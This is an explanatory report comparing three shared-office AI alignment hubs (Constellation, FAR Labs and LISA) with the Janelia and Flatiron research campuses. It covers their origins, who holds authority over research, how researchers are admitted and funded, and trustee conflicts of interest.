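# Shared-Office AI Alignment Hubs and Donor-Owned Research Campuses Compared

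## The five places and the two structures

A shared-office AI alignment hub is a workplace that one organisation runs for AI safety researchers, most of whom work for other organisations or for themselves. Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley, California, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) are all hubs of this kind. On a donor-owned research campus, one philanthropy owns the institute, employs the scientists and pays for the research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US philanthropy for biomedical research, runs Janelia Research Campus in Virginia this way, and the Simons Foundation, a private foundation for mathematics and basic science, does the same with the Flatiron Institute in New York. Flatiron occupies a city building, so "campus" refers to its organisation rather than its grounds.

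AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Alignment is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. The harms Constellation lists are permanent loss of human control to AIs, mass deaths or human extinction, and the lock-in of authoritarian regimes. Janelia and Flatiron work in biology and computational science, not alignment, so this report compares them with the hubs as models of organisation.

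A hub's host is the organisation that runs its premises and decides who may use them. A member organisation is an independent organisation whose staff work from the hub. It hires its own people and sets their tasks, while the host provides desks, meals and the company of others who work there.

### A researcher in each structure

Joseph Miller was a research engineer at FAR AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that now writes its name FAR.AI, when he spent time as a visitor at LISA's London office. In a testimonial that LISA published, he recalled questioning Arthur Conmy directly about a paper Conmy had written, which Miller was studying for follow-up work. Conmy was using the office as a scholar in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Hosts choose which testimonials to publish, so this one is poor evidence of what a typical visitor gains, but it does illustrate that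 people sharing LISA's office answered to different organisations.

Gerry Rubin, a geneticist, has worked under two arrangements. In 1999 he was an HHMI investigator. HHMI employs its investigators, but other institutions, often universities, house their laboratories. He took charge of planning Janelia in 2002 and became its first director. There, HHMI also put up the building and paid for the research inside it. It built homes on the campus too. According to Janelia's own history, these included a housing village and guest house, then apartment buildings of 60 units in 2011 and 84 units in 2015. A scientist on the campus can therefore have HHMI as employer, funder and landlord.

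The main practical difference for scientists is time. Olga Troyanskaya, who leads the genomics group in Flatiron's Center for Computational Biology, said that not having to chase grants lets her get properly into projects. Her project was HumanBase, a repository she had wanted to build since becoming a professor. It merges thousands of genomics and gene-expression datasets to work out how molecular circuits function in each human tissue. Her remark comes from the Simons Foundation's own anniversary book, *The Flatiron Institute*, so it deserves the same caution as Miller's. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because a Janelia scientist depends on one institution for salary, laboratory and budget. Miller, by contrast, would still have had a job at FAR AI if LISA had closed.

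### Constellation, FAR Labs and LISA

Constellation began inside Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. In June 2023 it was a Redwood project, and professionals from roughly 20 organisations used its office, according to *Constellation — Coworking Space*, the record of a grant for the space from Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025). Nate Thomas, a co-founder of Constellation and its former chief executive, previously co-founded and led Redwood, according to *Nate Thomas*, his profile on the organisation-chart site The Org. Constellation Institute, an independent nonprofit, now runs the space in downtown Berkeley, which it advertises as thirteen seconds from the nearest train stop.

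Constellation (2026) reported in a March job posting that more than 200 people from dozens of AI safety organisations used it each week. They do technical safety research and write policy memos and scenarios of how AI might develop. The people Constellation quotes on its website illustrate the mix: Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University. Constellation's stated scope has narrowed since 2023, when the grant record described projects to improve "the long-run future of humanity", with risky technologies as one example.

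Constellation calls itself an independent research center, but most of the research done there belongs to others. Its staff page lists 33 people, among them programme managers, finance and operations staff, an IT specialist and an executive chef. None has the job title "researcher", though several have done research elsewhere. *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka that draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes Constellation as a coworking space, meeting centre and physical node for the AI safety community. That description fits the staff list better than "research center" does.

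FAR Labs has a different sort of host, a research institute. FAR.AI, founded in July 2022, opened FAR Labs in downtown Berkeley in March 2023 as a coworking space for its own staff and for outsiders. By that autumn it had about 30 members, most of them from four anchor organisations. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) lists the occupants at the end of the year as FAR.AI, MATS, the research group AI Impacts and several independent researchers. By autumn 2025 more than 40 researchers, practitioners and safety advocates worked there, according to FAR.AI's job advertisement *Co-working Space Manager*. FAR.AI's own projects in 2023 included finding vulnerabilities in superhuman Go-playing programs, training models from feedback in ordinary language, and testing how models behave. Because its host does its own research, FAR Labs is the hub most like a campus, but it still counts as a hub because the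 other occupants answer to their own organisations.

LISA opened in September 2023. Its announcement named a team of six, including James Fox, Mike Brozowski and Ryan Kidd, and an advisory board of five. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing London. They wrote that it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, that many capable people there could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family, and that the British government had just set up an AI safety institute. They also argued that, because AI safety has no agreed framework and nobody can say which line of research will pay off, a hub that houses many lines makes it less likely that they all fail together. This argument supports variety more than it supports putting that variety in one building. For the shared building, they relied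 on a separate claim that researchers working alone are less productive.

LISA's early occupants included Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour; Leap Labs, a start-up; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety; and training programmes such as ARENA. LISA became a registered charity only in January 2025, under the legal name Safe AI London Ltd, according to its Charity Commission register entry, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. When it advertised for a chief executive early that year, it had five full-time staff at its office near Old Street. Apollo and BlueDot were still based there, along with individual researchers who had ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities.

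### Janelia and Flatiron

The campuses started with a donor's decision. In 1999 Tom Cech, a Nobel laureate about to become HHMI's president, met Rubin to discuss other ways HHMI might support science. HHMI already employed scientists at other institutions, which had worked well. But Cech, Rubin and their colleagues thought some deep questions needed people from several disciplines in one place. They also saw too few scientists building new research tools, and too few posts in which experienced scientists could keep doing experiments instead of managing them.

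Rubin's team studied the best periods of two earlier laboratories, the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, and AT&T's Bell Labs. It adopted working rules from them that included small groups, leaders who still work at the bench, internal funding, strong support facilities and limited tenure. HHMI broke ground in Ashburn, Virginia, in 2003, before deciding what the scientists would study. After workshops in 2004, it settled on how circuits of neurons process information and on the imaging and computing methods needed to observe this. The campus opened in 2006 around a research building 900 feet long. HHMI has since begun choosing 15-year research areas by open competition, and it launched the first in October 2018.

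Flatiron grew out of a meeting in June 2012, when the Simons Foundation gathered a panel of scientists in upstate New York to discuss large collaborations in particular sciences. Ingrid Daubechies, a mathematician at Duke University, instead proposed an institute that would build mathematical tools and software for very large datasets. Jim Simons, who had made his career modelling such data, first as a codebreaker and then at his hedge fund, Renaissance Technologies, liked the idea. He built the institute in-house rather than paying a university to set it up, because he wanted to take part in the exchange of ideas himself. A hub's host could not act on that motive in the same way, because a host does not choose its members' projects.

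The Flatiron Institute began in 2013 as the Simons Center for Data Analysis, which worked on computational biology. In 2016 it became the much larger Flatiron Institute, in a building across the street from the foundation's headquarters. By about 2019 it had more than 150 computational scientists and software engineers in four centres, for biology, astrophysics, quantum physics and mathematics, with a fifth planned for neuroscience. Its founders were trying to fix a problem with how universities produce research software. The software takes years of steady work, but grants rarely pay for that, so professors hand the programming to graduate students, and when a student leaves, nobody can maintain the program.

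At two of the three hubs, the occupants came before the separate legal body. LISA opened sixteen months before it registered as a charity, and Constellation housed about 20 organisations while it was still another nonprofit's project. HHMI had the money, the institution and a building under way before it had a research question. This difference in origin explains much of what follows about authority and money.

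### How many people, and counted how

| Place | Opened | Host or owner | People, with date | Who employs the researchers | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | In use by June 2023 | Constellation Institute | More than 200 users a week (March 2026) | Mostly outside organisations | AI safety, including policy and forecasting |
| FAR Labs | March 2023 | FAR.AI | More than 40 users (autumn 2025) | FAR.AI and outside organisations; some are independent | AI safety |
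| LISA | September 2023 | Safe AI London Ltd | No total; individual researchers from more than 50 outside bodies (early 2025) | Mostly outside organisations; some are independent | AI safety |
| Janelia | 2006 | HHMI | No headcount in its published history | HHMI | Neural circuits and imaging at first; later areas by competition |
| Flatiron | 2016 | Simons Foundation | More than 150 employees (about 2019) | Simons Foundation | Computational biology, astrophysics, quantum physics, mathematics |

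The figures in the fourth column measure different things. A weekly user came in during the week, perhaps for one afternoon. A member has permission to use the space but may not come. An employee is on the payroll. If each of Constellation's 200 weekly users came two days out of five, about 80 desks would be enough for them, while a campus with 200 employees would need far more room.

Constellation's published figures disagree. An undated advertisement on its own site, *Operations Generalist*, gives more than 100 people a week, plus hundreds of shorter visits a year, while another posting gives a higher figure. The two postings share most of their wording, so the lower figure is probably from an earlier version. The posting with the higher figure has a date only because an outside job board reposted it, under the name of an unrelated software company. All the current hub counts come from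 recruitment material, in which organisations have good reason to sound busy.

Hub staff are counted separately from users. Constellation has 33 staff and LISA has five, who support the users. FAR.AI's 30 or more staff in 2025 include researchers, some of whom may also be among the 40 people counted at FAR Labs. Flatiron employs its scientists. Its owner, the Simons Foundation, most recently reported more than 500 employees, about half of them scientists, but that figure includes the foundation's grantmaking staff, so it doesn't give Flatiron's exact size. Constellation is clearly the largest hub by users, and Flatiron's staff is of the same order of magnitude as Constellation's user count, but the figures are too imprecise for a finer ranking.

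### Limits of the comparison

The most obvious difference is age. Janelia has been open for twenty years and Flatiron for ten, while LISA and FAR Labs have been open for about three. A campus that set out to support work over 15 years has had time to show results, but no hub has been open long enough to be judged over a similar period.

The field of research partly determines the structure. Much alignment research needs a desk, a laptop and computing power that a team can rent over the internet, so a small host can house a dozen organisations in one office. Janelia's biologists need laboratories, specialised microscopes and people to run them, which a host with five staff could not provide. Flatiron is closer to the alignment hubs because its scientists write software and run simulations, although it does have a supercomputer in its basement.

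The effect of wealth is harder to separate out. HHMI and the Simons Foundation are far richer than any of the hubs' hosts, so when one of their institutes does something well, the cause may be the single employer or the money. A poor campus and a rich hub would help tell the two apart, but neither is among these five places.

The two structures also overlap. FAR.AI employs some of the people who work at FAR Labs, and Constellation runs funded fellowships, which give it more say over some researchers than a landlord has. Troyanskaya is a professor as well as a Flatiron group leader. HHMI still employs scientists who work in other institutions' laboratories, as it did before it built Janelia.

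## Who has authority over the research

On a campus, a single chain of authority runs from the owner's board to the person who picks the next experiment. A hub usually has separate chains, one from the host's board to the staff who run the building and another within each occupant's employer.

### Janelia

HHMI's trustees are responsible for the whole organisation, and under them a president and senior executives run it from headquarters in Maryland. Those executives help lead the campus, according to Janelia, but its executive director, Nelson Spruston, is in charge there. Spruston sets research priorities with the heads of the research areas. Vivek Jayaraman heads a 15-year programme on how the brain produces cognition, and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz heads another on cell physiology. Luke Lavis and Stephan Saalfeld head two core areas, molecular tools and computation, which supply the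 programmes with methods.

HHMI picks the head of a new research area at Janelia and the question it will study, and the head picks most of the other scientists. According to HHMI's *Research Head/Senior Group Leader, Janelia Research Campus*, the winner of one competition would assemble a team of up to four more senior group leaders and eight to ten early-career group leaders.

A group leader (a scientist who runs a small Janelia laboratory as an HHMI employee) directs the laboratory's daily work. Applicants propose their own research problem, which has to fit one of Janelia's areas. Janelia appoints group leaders for up to ten years, with a review at five. It covers the whole cost of the research and pays for two scientists in the group during the first five years and four after that. Group leaders don't have to teach, but Janelia expects them to do hands-on work. A group leader who wants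 a third scientist in year two has to persuade Janelia, whereas a university professor can apply for another grant.

Group leaders have authority over the postdoctoral scientists in their laboratories. Candidates write to group leaders directly, and Janelia appoints postdocs one year at a time, for five years at most. A postdoc whose project disappoints the group leader could lose the job within a year, while the group leader has no scheduled review until year five.

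Outside scientists have only an advisory role. Janelia's Advisory Board advises the executive director on policy and direction, but the director's plans are the ones it is most likely to criticise. The board would be a stronger check if it reported to HHMI's trustees.

A scientist in conflict with a manager can talk confidentially to Janelia's ombuds, Julie Muroff, but that conversation does not start a formal complaint. To file one under HHMI's *Complaint Resolution Procedure*, the employee has to go to a manager, the personnel department or an outside hotline, and an HHMI representative then investigates. The procedure covers workplace complaints, so it would probably not help a group leader who thought HHMI had misjudged the science.

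### Flatiron

Flatiron is a division of the Simons Foundation, so the foundation's trustees have the highest authority over it. According to the foundation, Marilyn Simons, who set it up with her husband Jim, chairs the board, and David Spergel has been president since 2021. Spergel, an astrophysicist, directed Flatiron's astrophysics centre when the institute opened, so the centre directors work under someone who used to do their job.

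Each Flatiron centre has one or two directors and several research groups. In the institute's first year, Spergel directed the astrophysics centre and co-led its statistical astronomy group, so he was doing some of the research he had the power to redirect. The Simons Foundation's account from that year, *Flatiron Institute*, also lists group leaders with joint university posts, including Rachel Somerville of Rutgers and Greg Bryan of Columbia, who ran the galaxy formation group together. If the foundation had decided against their work, both would still have had their university posts, a fallback that Janelia group leaders lack.

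Outside scientists influence Flatiron mainly by bringing it problems. Leslie Greengard, then director of the biology centre, wanted its computing tied to concrete questions. Its researchers usually had outside collaborators, who had no authority over them but whose experiments affected what they modelled. For example, a laboratory at New York University had designed a light-responsive version of a diabetes drug, and three of the centre's scientists worked on modelling and perhaps improving it.

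Andrew Millis, a physicist at Columbia, was the foundation's associate director for physics when it chose him to co-direct the institute's planned quantum centre. The appointment gave him a say over money both inside and outside the institute, because the foundation also funds physicists at universities. A person in both posts could see which problems suited a grant and which suited the institute, but would also have a reason to favour his own centre.

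### Constellation

Constellation Institute is a nonprofit with its own board. According to its job advertisement *Director of Business Operations* (2026), the board's four members in April 2026 were co-founders Nate Thomas and James Bregan; Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI; and Cullen O'Keefe, research director of the Institute for Law & AI. Meghna Mann was president at the time, and Nicole Ross was director of convening, the side of the organisation that runs events and brings occupants together.

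Constellation has since made Ross its interim chief executive and given Ross's old job to Alexandra Bates, also on an interim basis. Mann no longer appears on the staff page. If the advertisement was up to date, the change came after the middle of April 2026. The staff page has no date or reason for it. One biography there still mentions a president, but nobody listed now holds that post.

The change probably mattered little to a Redwood or Epoch AI researcher who works in the building, because neither Mann nor Ross could set that person's tasks. A new chief executive can change who gets in, which events take place and how the staff spend their time, whereas a new executive director at Janelia would help set the research priorities of the whole campus.

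The board has close ties to the organisation it oversees. Thomas was Constellation's chief executive before he became an ordinary director, and his co-founder Bregan was on the payroll in 2024. They know the organisation well, but a successor may find it hard to undo a founder's decisions while the founder is on the board. Thomas also chaired the board of Redwood, which worked at Constellation, while he ran Constellation, according to Redwood Research's profile of him. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a profile that draws on the 2023 tax filing, classes Constellation as subordinate to Redwood. Redwood had handed over the Constellation programme that year, and by 2026 Thomas was the only director whom the advertisement linked to Redwood.

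A grantmaker from Constellation's main funder probably sat on Constellation's board too. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*, a summary of the tax filings, lists Eli Rose without pay for 2023 and 2024. It omits titles, but the form requires a charity to list its directors, officers and best-paid staff, and an unpaid person on that list is usually a director. Rose led a grantmaking team at the main funder, according to Coefficient Giving's *Eli Rose*. He was not among Constellation's four directors in April 2026, and MATS's *Benjamin Chang* describes him as a former Coefficient Giving employee who is starting an AI strategy organisation with a Constellation resident. A grantmaker on the board can monitor how the host spends its money but gains no formal authority over the occupants' research.

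Constellation's main power over research is choosing whom to include and support. In *Program Manager*, another job advertisement, it calls its network "curated". It supports work within its own focus areas, partly with direct funding. An organisation working outside those areas keeps its agenda but may not get support.

People outside Constellation often direct the work of its fellows (researchers admitted for a fixed period). Constellation's research programmes team supports its own Astra Fellowship and fellowships for the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Henry Sleight, now on Constellation's staff, was an Astra fellow supervised by Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic.

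### LISA and its trustees

Safe AI London Ltd, the legal body behind LISA, is a company, formed in June 2023, that registered as a charity after its members adopted new articles in July 2024. Under English charity law, trustees control a charity's work and management on behalf of its beneficiaries. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees: Charles Ciumei, a senior barrister, who is the chair; Ryan Kidd, co-director of the training programme MATS; Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI; David Norman; Andrew Sutton; and Connor Campbell, who joined in March 2026.

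LISA's beneficiaries are the public, not the people who work in its office. The Charity Commission records its purposes as advancing education in AI safety through research and public debate, and protecting public safety by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI. The trustees would have to refuse a member organisation that wanted a cheap office that did nothing for those purposes. LISA may conduct research as well as support it, so the trustees could hire researchers without changing its purposes.

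LISA's early plans placed day-to-day authority lower down. In a funding proposal written after its first months of operation, LISA put its research director, operations director and advisory board in charge of new memberships. The board consisted of leaders of member organisations, and *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, lists Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs among them. Unlike Janelia's advisers, who have no part in decisions, LISA's helped choose who shared their office. They knew the field and had to live with the result, but they could also keep out a rival or favour work like their own. LISA meant to limit these risks by supporting many research agendas and asking outside supervisors and employers for references. It later advertised for a chief executive, who may have taken over some of these decisions.

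LISA planned to check regularly whether its individual residents' work still belonged there, which implies that it could ask them to leave. It planned closer supervision for the research fellows it hoped to fund itself, though it was still looking for the money when it wrote the plan. The fellows would meet the research director every two weeks for criticism and advice, and report on progress every three months. The plan suggests that a host gains authority over research when it starts paying for it.

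### Trustees with other jobs in the field

Kidd and Gleave bring LISA knowledge that a trustee from outside the field would take years to acquire. Gleave has run a hub in Berkeley since 2023. MATS selects and trains new researchers, some of whom then need somewhere to work. In a proposal, LISA said it would use the experience of choosing MATS participants when it judged applicants, and it named FAR.AI and Constellation as centres with which it wanted closer partnerships.

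The overlap was once greater. LISA's early proposal listed two unpaid non-executive directors, Kidd and Christian Smith, who were both co-directors of MATS. Kidd is now one of six trustees, and Smith is no longer on the board. MATS has used LISA's office, so a board whose two non-executive directors both came from MATS would have been poorly placed to decide how many desks MATS should get, or at what price.

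Gleave's position raises a different problem because FAR.AI and LISA both run hubs and may compete for the same funders or operations staff. If a funder had money for only one new hub programme, Gleave would have a duty to each organisation and could not fully serve both.

English law permits such overlaps but regulates the conflicts of interest they can create. Because LISA is a company, its trustees are also company directors, and the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to avoid situations where their outside interests may conflict with the company's. They must also declare any interest in a proposed transaction to the other directors before the company enters into it. Under the charity regulator's guidance, trustees should identify conflicts, stop them from affecting decisions and keep a record. These include "conflicts of loyalty", in which a trustee owes a duty to another organisation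 but doesn't gain personally.

If MATS asked LISA for fifty desks at a reduced price, Kidd would have to declare his post at MATS, and he would normally leave the discussion and not vote. Five trustees would remain, or four if Gleave also had an interest. That is enough for a proper decision, which is one reason the larger board is an improvement.

These rules work best for a single decision with an obvious interested party, and do much less about shared opinions. Kidd could honestly believe that mentoring programmes like MATS are the best way to produce good researchers, and the law would not require him to sit out a discussion of LISA's general strategy. The variety of research that LISA wants to house is also harder to maintain if the same few people judge who looks promising in both Berkeley and London.

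### FAR.AI as employer and host

FAR Labs is a programme of FAR.AI, so the management that runs the hub also employs researchers and chooses their projects. At the end of 2023 Gleave was chief executive and Karl Berzins chief operating officer, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*. FAR.AI had five technical staff. It tried several research directions and put more people on those that looked best. It favoured problems too big for a lone researcher or an academic group but of little interest to for-profit companies. FAR.AI could reassign its own engineers to another problem, but not the AI Impacts staff who shared the office.

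A host that does research knows from its own work what researchers need, but it also has its own interests. Three people at FAR.AI supported its research, ran FAR Labs and organised its events, so helping members left them less time for FAR.AI's own work. FAR.AI also hoped to add up to five technical staff over the following year, in a space with about 40 members. If desks ran short, FAR.AI would have had to divide them between its own staff and other members.

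Members might also hesitate to discuss an unfinished idea near a larger team that looks for promising ideas to expand. Working so close together could also lead to a partnership, and FAR.AI says it often works with outside researchers. No member appears to have publicly complained of unfair treatment, though people who depend on a host for their office have reason to keep such complaints private. Constellation and LISA have less of this problem because in-house research is at most a small part of what they do.

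| Place | Highest authority | Who chooses a researcher's project | Who can end a researcher's job | What the host or owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia | HHMI's trustees | Group leader, within a research area | HHMI | Hire, redirect, review and dismiss |
| Flatiron | Simons Foundation's trustees | Centre directors and group leaders | Simons Foundation, though some staff have had a second post at a university | Hire, redirect and dismiss |
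| Constellation | Its own board | Occupant's employer, or a fellow's mentor | Occupant's employer | Admit, refuse or remove; fund some work |
| LISA | Six trustees | Occupant's employer; independent researchers choose for themselves | Occupant's employer | Admit, refuse or remove |
| FAR Labs | FAR.AI's board | FAR.AI for its staff; other employers for theirs | FAR.AI for its staff; other employers for theirs | All of the above for its own staff; admit, refuse or remove for others |

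### When leaders think a project will fail

If a Janelia group leader has spent three years on a new way of imaging neurons, and Spruston and the head of the research area come to think it will not work, they can say so and offer advice. They might also direct more of the support staff's time to other laboratories, since those staff answer to Janelia's management and not to the group leader. The published terms include no formal review until year five, so Janelia would ordinarily wait two more years before deciding whether to end the appointment or let it continue with a larger group. HHMI, the employer, could presumably act sooner, but it promises group leaders time for long and difficult projects, and early dismissals would make that promise less credible to future applicants.

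Spruston can overrule the area head, and HHMI's executives and trustees can overrule Spruston. The Advisory Board can argue against a decision but cannot overrule it. A group leader may be able to move to another institution as an HHMI investigator, but HHMI makes that decision too, in a "transition review" described in its *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*.

Suppose a three-person organisation at LISA is working on a way to interpret the internal workings of AI models, and LISA's leadership thinks the method is a dead end. LISA can tell them so the same day and decide to give their desks to someone else, without waiting until year five. Members of the advisory board might object, and the trustees could reverse the decision. If the organisation has to leave, it keeps its staff, grants and code. Losing a cheap office and good company may slow the work, but only the organisation's own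 board or funders can stop it.

Leaders at Janelia can end a project but are slow to do it, while leaders at LISA can act quickly but can only make the project move elsewhere. Which is better depends on how often leaders are right. Ending a hopeless project at Janelia frees a laboratory and several salaries for a better one, whereas removing one from LISA frees only a few desks. If the leaders are wrong, Janelia may lose a good idea, while a project removed from LISA can continue elsewhere.

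If LISA's founders are right that it is hard to predict which AI safety research will succeed, there is a good case for giving hosts little power to end projects. The case is weaker when a project uses equipment that others need, as an imaging project at Janelia may.

At FAR Labs, if Gleave decided that a method was hopeless, he could move a FAR.AI engineer to another project that week, while a researcher from another organisation could keep using the method at the next desk.

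## How researchers get in and how long they stay

A hub's host influences research mainly by choosing whom to admit and for how long. People who work for a member organisation usually get a desk through their employer. Others apply on their own or join a fellowship or training programme that uses the building. On a campus, nearly everyone gets in by taking a job with the owner, although Janelia also runs a programme for visiting scientists.

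### Long-term places at the hubs

According to Constellation's *Programs*, established people and teams in Constellation's network can get ongoing access to the building if their work closely fits its mission and benefits from being near the others there. *Programs* doesn't specify a length of stay, fee or selection test for this route. A newcomer could start with a short visit, which Constellation offers to AI safety and security specialists and to experienced people from other industries. A bank's security engineer considering a change of field might get in this way, but would probably have to become known there before asking for ongoing access.

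LISA's early selectors looked for agreement with its mission, research competence and cultural fit. Individuals applying to be residents normally needed a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. Selectors could use "cultural fit" to turn away almost anyone, though a small office has reason to worry about a disruptive member. Fox and colleagues also wanted to give most support to people who already had mentors or collaborators. LISA hosted a limited number of short visits free and charged long-term residents at rates that depended on their circumstances. It invited people who couldn't pay to get in touch anyway.

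LISA's *Membership Overview* listed affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation members, but what appears to be the later version, *Membership overview*, lists only visiting and organisation members. Visiting members mainly work elsewhere and can use the communal areas and book a desk. An organisation's staff can reserve fixed desks, and the organisation can ask for a private office or run events. An independent researcher who wants a permanent desk therefore has no obvious category, which is awkward for a charity whose mission includes supporting individual researchers. The change may suit LISA's staff, since one application from an organisation can cover several people.

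LISA also keeps the right to withdraw membership entirely at its own discretion, including from an individual employee of a member organisation or participant in a programme. For example, it could bar one Apollo engineer from the office while the rest of Apollo stayed.

Researchers can also enter through outside programmes. LISA offers desks, meeting rooms and talks to programmes that support its charitable purpose. These programmes choose their own participants, so LISA might never assess the research of someone who works in its office as part of one. For its winter 2027 round, LASR Labs selects people through a skills assessment and an interview. Its supervisors usually come from Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Apollo and universities. The fellowship described in Pivotal's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* ran at LISA for about nine weeks,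 from 9 February to 10 April 2026.

FAR Labs has the broadest published entry rule. Its 2023 call for members, *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, opened membership to people actively working on AI safety, including governance, or on related matters such as advocacy and fundraising. It gave priority to organisations and hoped to add one to three, plus perhaps a handful of independent members. Members' fees covered daily expenses, and the office ran at cost or a slight loss. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, visitors can now stay free for up to four weeks, and fees for longer memberships still cover operating costs. FAR.AI states no maximum length for these memberships, but an independent researcher whose grant runs out may be unable to keep paying.

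### Constellation's own fellowships

The Visiting Fellowship is for people who already work full time on AI safety. Constellation admits a new group each quarter for three to six months. It covers travel, housing in Berkeley and meals but doesn't pay a stipend, according to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*. Applicants who can't afford to come without pay can say so when applying, and Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help find funding. Fellows choose their own hours and have no compulsory activities, but Constellation expects them in the office at least three days a week on average. They can hold the fellowship for at most six months in any two years.

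In an earlier call for applicants, Constellation described the ideal candidate as someone who already had funding and either had a mentor or could work without one. The programme therefore suits a university researcher whose department keeps paying her while she spends a term in Berkeley, for example, but does little to help someone who needs a first job in the field.

Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship for people making that move. Fellows work full time, usually in Berkeley, and meet a mentor and a research manager every week. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* gives the length as five months, but the round that began on 5 January 2026 ran to the end of March, with an extension to the end of June. The current round runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive $8,400 a month. Fellows in the empirical stream, who run machine-learning experiments, also get up to $15,000 a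 month for computing. Those in strategy and governance get $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences.

For the current round, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes a selection process with an initial screening, a coding test and reference check, further work tests, and an interview. Applicants need strong Python skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. Constellation pairs successful applicants with mentors at the start of the programme, and each pair agrees on a project.

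In strategy and governance, some mentors set work tests or ask for writing samples before the interview, so they can reject an applicant early. Constellation's overview lists 34 mentors for this stream, and 13 of them work for Coefficient Giving, Constellation's main funder. The funder's staff may therefore help decide who gets in as well as who gets a grant. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, the strongest applicants know the catastrophic risks from AI in depth. Constellation also lets a few fellows pursue independent research, but sets a high bar for them.

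Constellation asks Astra applicants for at least two references and encourages them to include one from someone in its network. Staff can weigh a reference more easily when they know the person who wrote it. Encouraging this favours people who already have contacts in the field, even though Constellation says it wants newcomers and that many of its most successful fellows came from neighbouring fields. A physicist who writes excellent code but has no such contacts would start at a disadvantage, though she could make up for it on the coding test.

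For foreign applicants, Constellation supports J-1 visas, which the United States gives to exchange visitors, and some work permissions for people on student visas. Fellows based in Britain can work from LISA instead, and in rare cases Constellation considers remote work.

### Fellowships with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI supervise the fellows in their own programmes, which Constellation supports. Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program use a Constellation form, according to the listing *AI Safety Fellow*. Anthropic then checks their references and gives them technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. The fellowship is 40 hours a week for four months and may be extended. Anthropic pays $3,850 a week in the United States and £2,310 in Britain. The American rate is about $16,700 a month, roughly twice Astra's stipend.

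Anthropic's fellows work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely in the United States, Britain or Canada. They need permission to work in one of those countries, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for the programme. A researcher in Brazil without that permission could apply to Astra but not to Anthropic. Anthropic designed the first round, in March 2025, mainly for mid-career technical professionals, but accepted applications from people at any stage. In June 2026 the programme required no publications or earlier machine-learning experience (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). Its next group was due to start in late September or October.

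The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is newer, announced in April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Applications closed on 3 May and OpenAI promised answers by 25 July, so an applicant might have waited twelve weeks for an answer and then had seven weeks to leave a job and move. OpenAI values research ability and judgement over formal credentials. It requires references and expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper or dataset. Fellows receive a monthly stipend and help with computing, and can work at Constellation or remotely.

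OpenAI's fellows get credits for its commercial service but no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows use open-source models and services that anyone can buy. This limits what they can study but lets them continue the same experiments after they leave. Both companies have a conflict of interest because they choose and supervise people who may study their products, though fellows can see this before they apply.

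### Appointments at Janelia and Flatiron

Janelia recruits group leaders who are ready to start their own laboratory. According to Janelia's *Group Leader*, graduate students, postdocs, heads of young laboratories, industry scientists and people returning from a career break can apply. Janelia looks for people who want to invent tools and methods rather than apply existing ones. Janelia's *Our Model* includes HHMI's motto, "People Not Projects", and a warning that the arrangement doesn't suit people who dislike risk. Modest advances count for little, and group leaders may not apply for outside grants. Zarixia Zavala-Ruiz, a senior director, oversees their recruitment, mentoring and review. Having one person oversee all three gives Janelia a consistent view of each group leader, but a group leader may hesitate to tell a mentor about a failing experiment if the reviewers could find out.

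HHMI's *Current Scientific Competitions*, in a copy from 2013, gave group leaders a first appointment of six years and then a review for reappointment every five, with no stated limit, so a successful one could in principle have stayed for a whole career. Under the present terms, even a very good group leader has to leave after ten years unless HHMI offers another post. The limit opens places for new people, but it may discourage a scientist from starting a difficult project in year seven.

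HHMI first asks scientists competing to head a new research area for a two-page proposal. In *Research Head/Senior Group Leader, Janelia Research Campus, USA*, it favoured problems that would be hard to pursue in a university or a biotechnology company. HHMI supports each area for 15 years, which can be longer than the appointments of the group leaders its head recruits at the start.

Flatiron's main fixed-term post is the Flatiron Research Fellowship, for people with a doctorate. Appointments last two years, with a third that depends on performance. The neuroscience centre generally grants the third year, according to Flatiron Institute's *Open Postdoc Positions*. It judges applicants on their past research, their plans, and how well both fit its existing people and projects. Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Research Fellow, Genomics, Center for Computational Biology* lists a salary of $91,000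 a year. Fellows work in the New York office, but at least those in the mathematics centre may work from home one day a week, according to Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Research Fellow, Center for Computational Mathematics*. Some fellows may qualify for subsidised housing nearby. Flatiron also recruits senior scientists, some of whom, like Somerville and Bryan, have kept their university posts.

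| Route | Who chooses | Length | Pay or fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term access, Constellation | Constellation | No stated limit | Not published |
| Visiting Fellowship, Constellation | Constellation | 3–6 months; at most 6 in any 2 years | Housing, travel and meals; no stipend |
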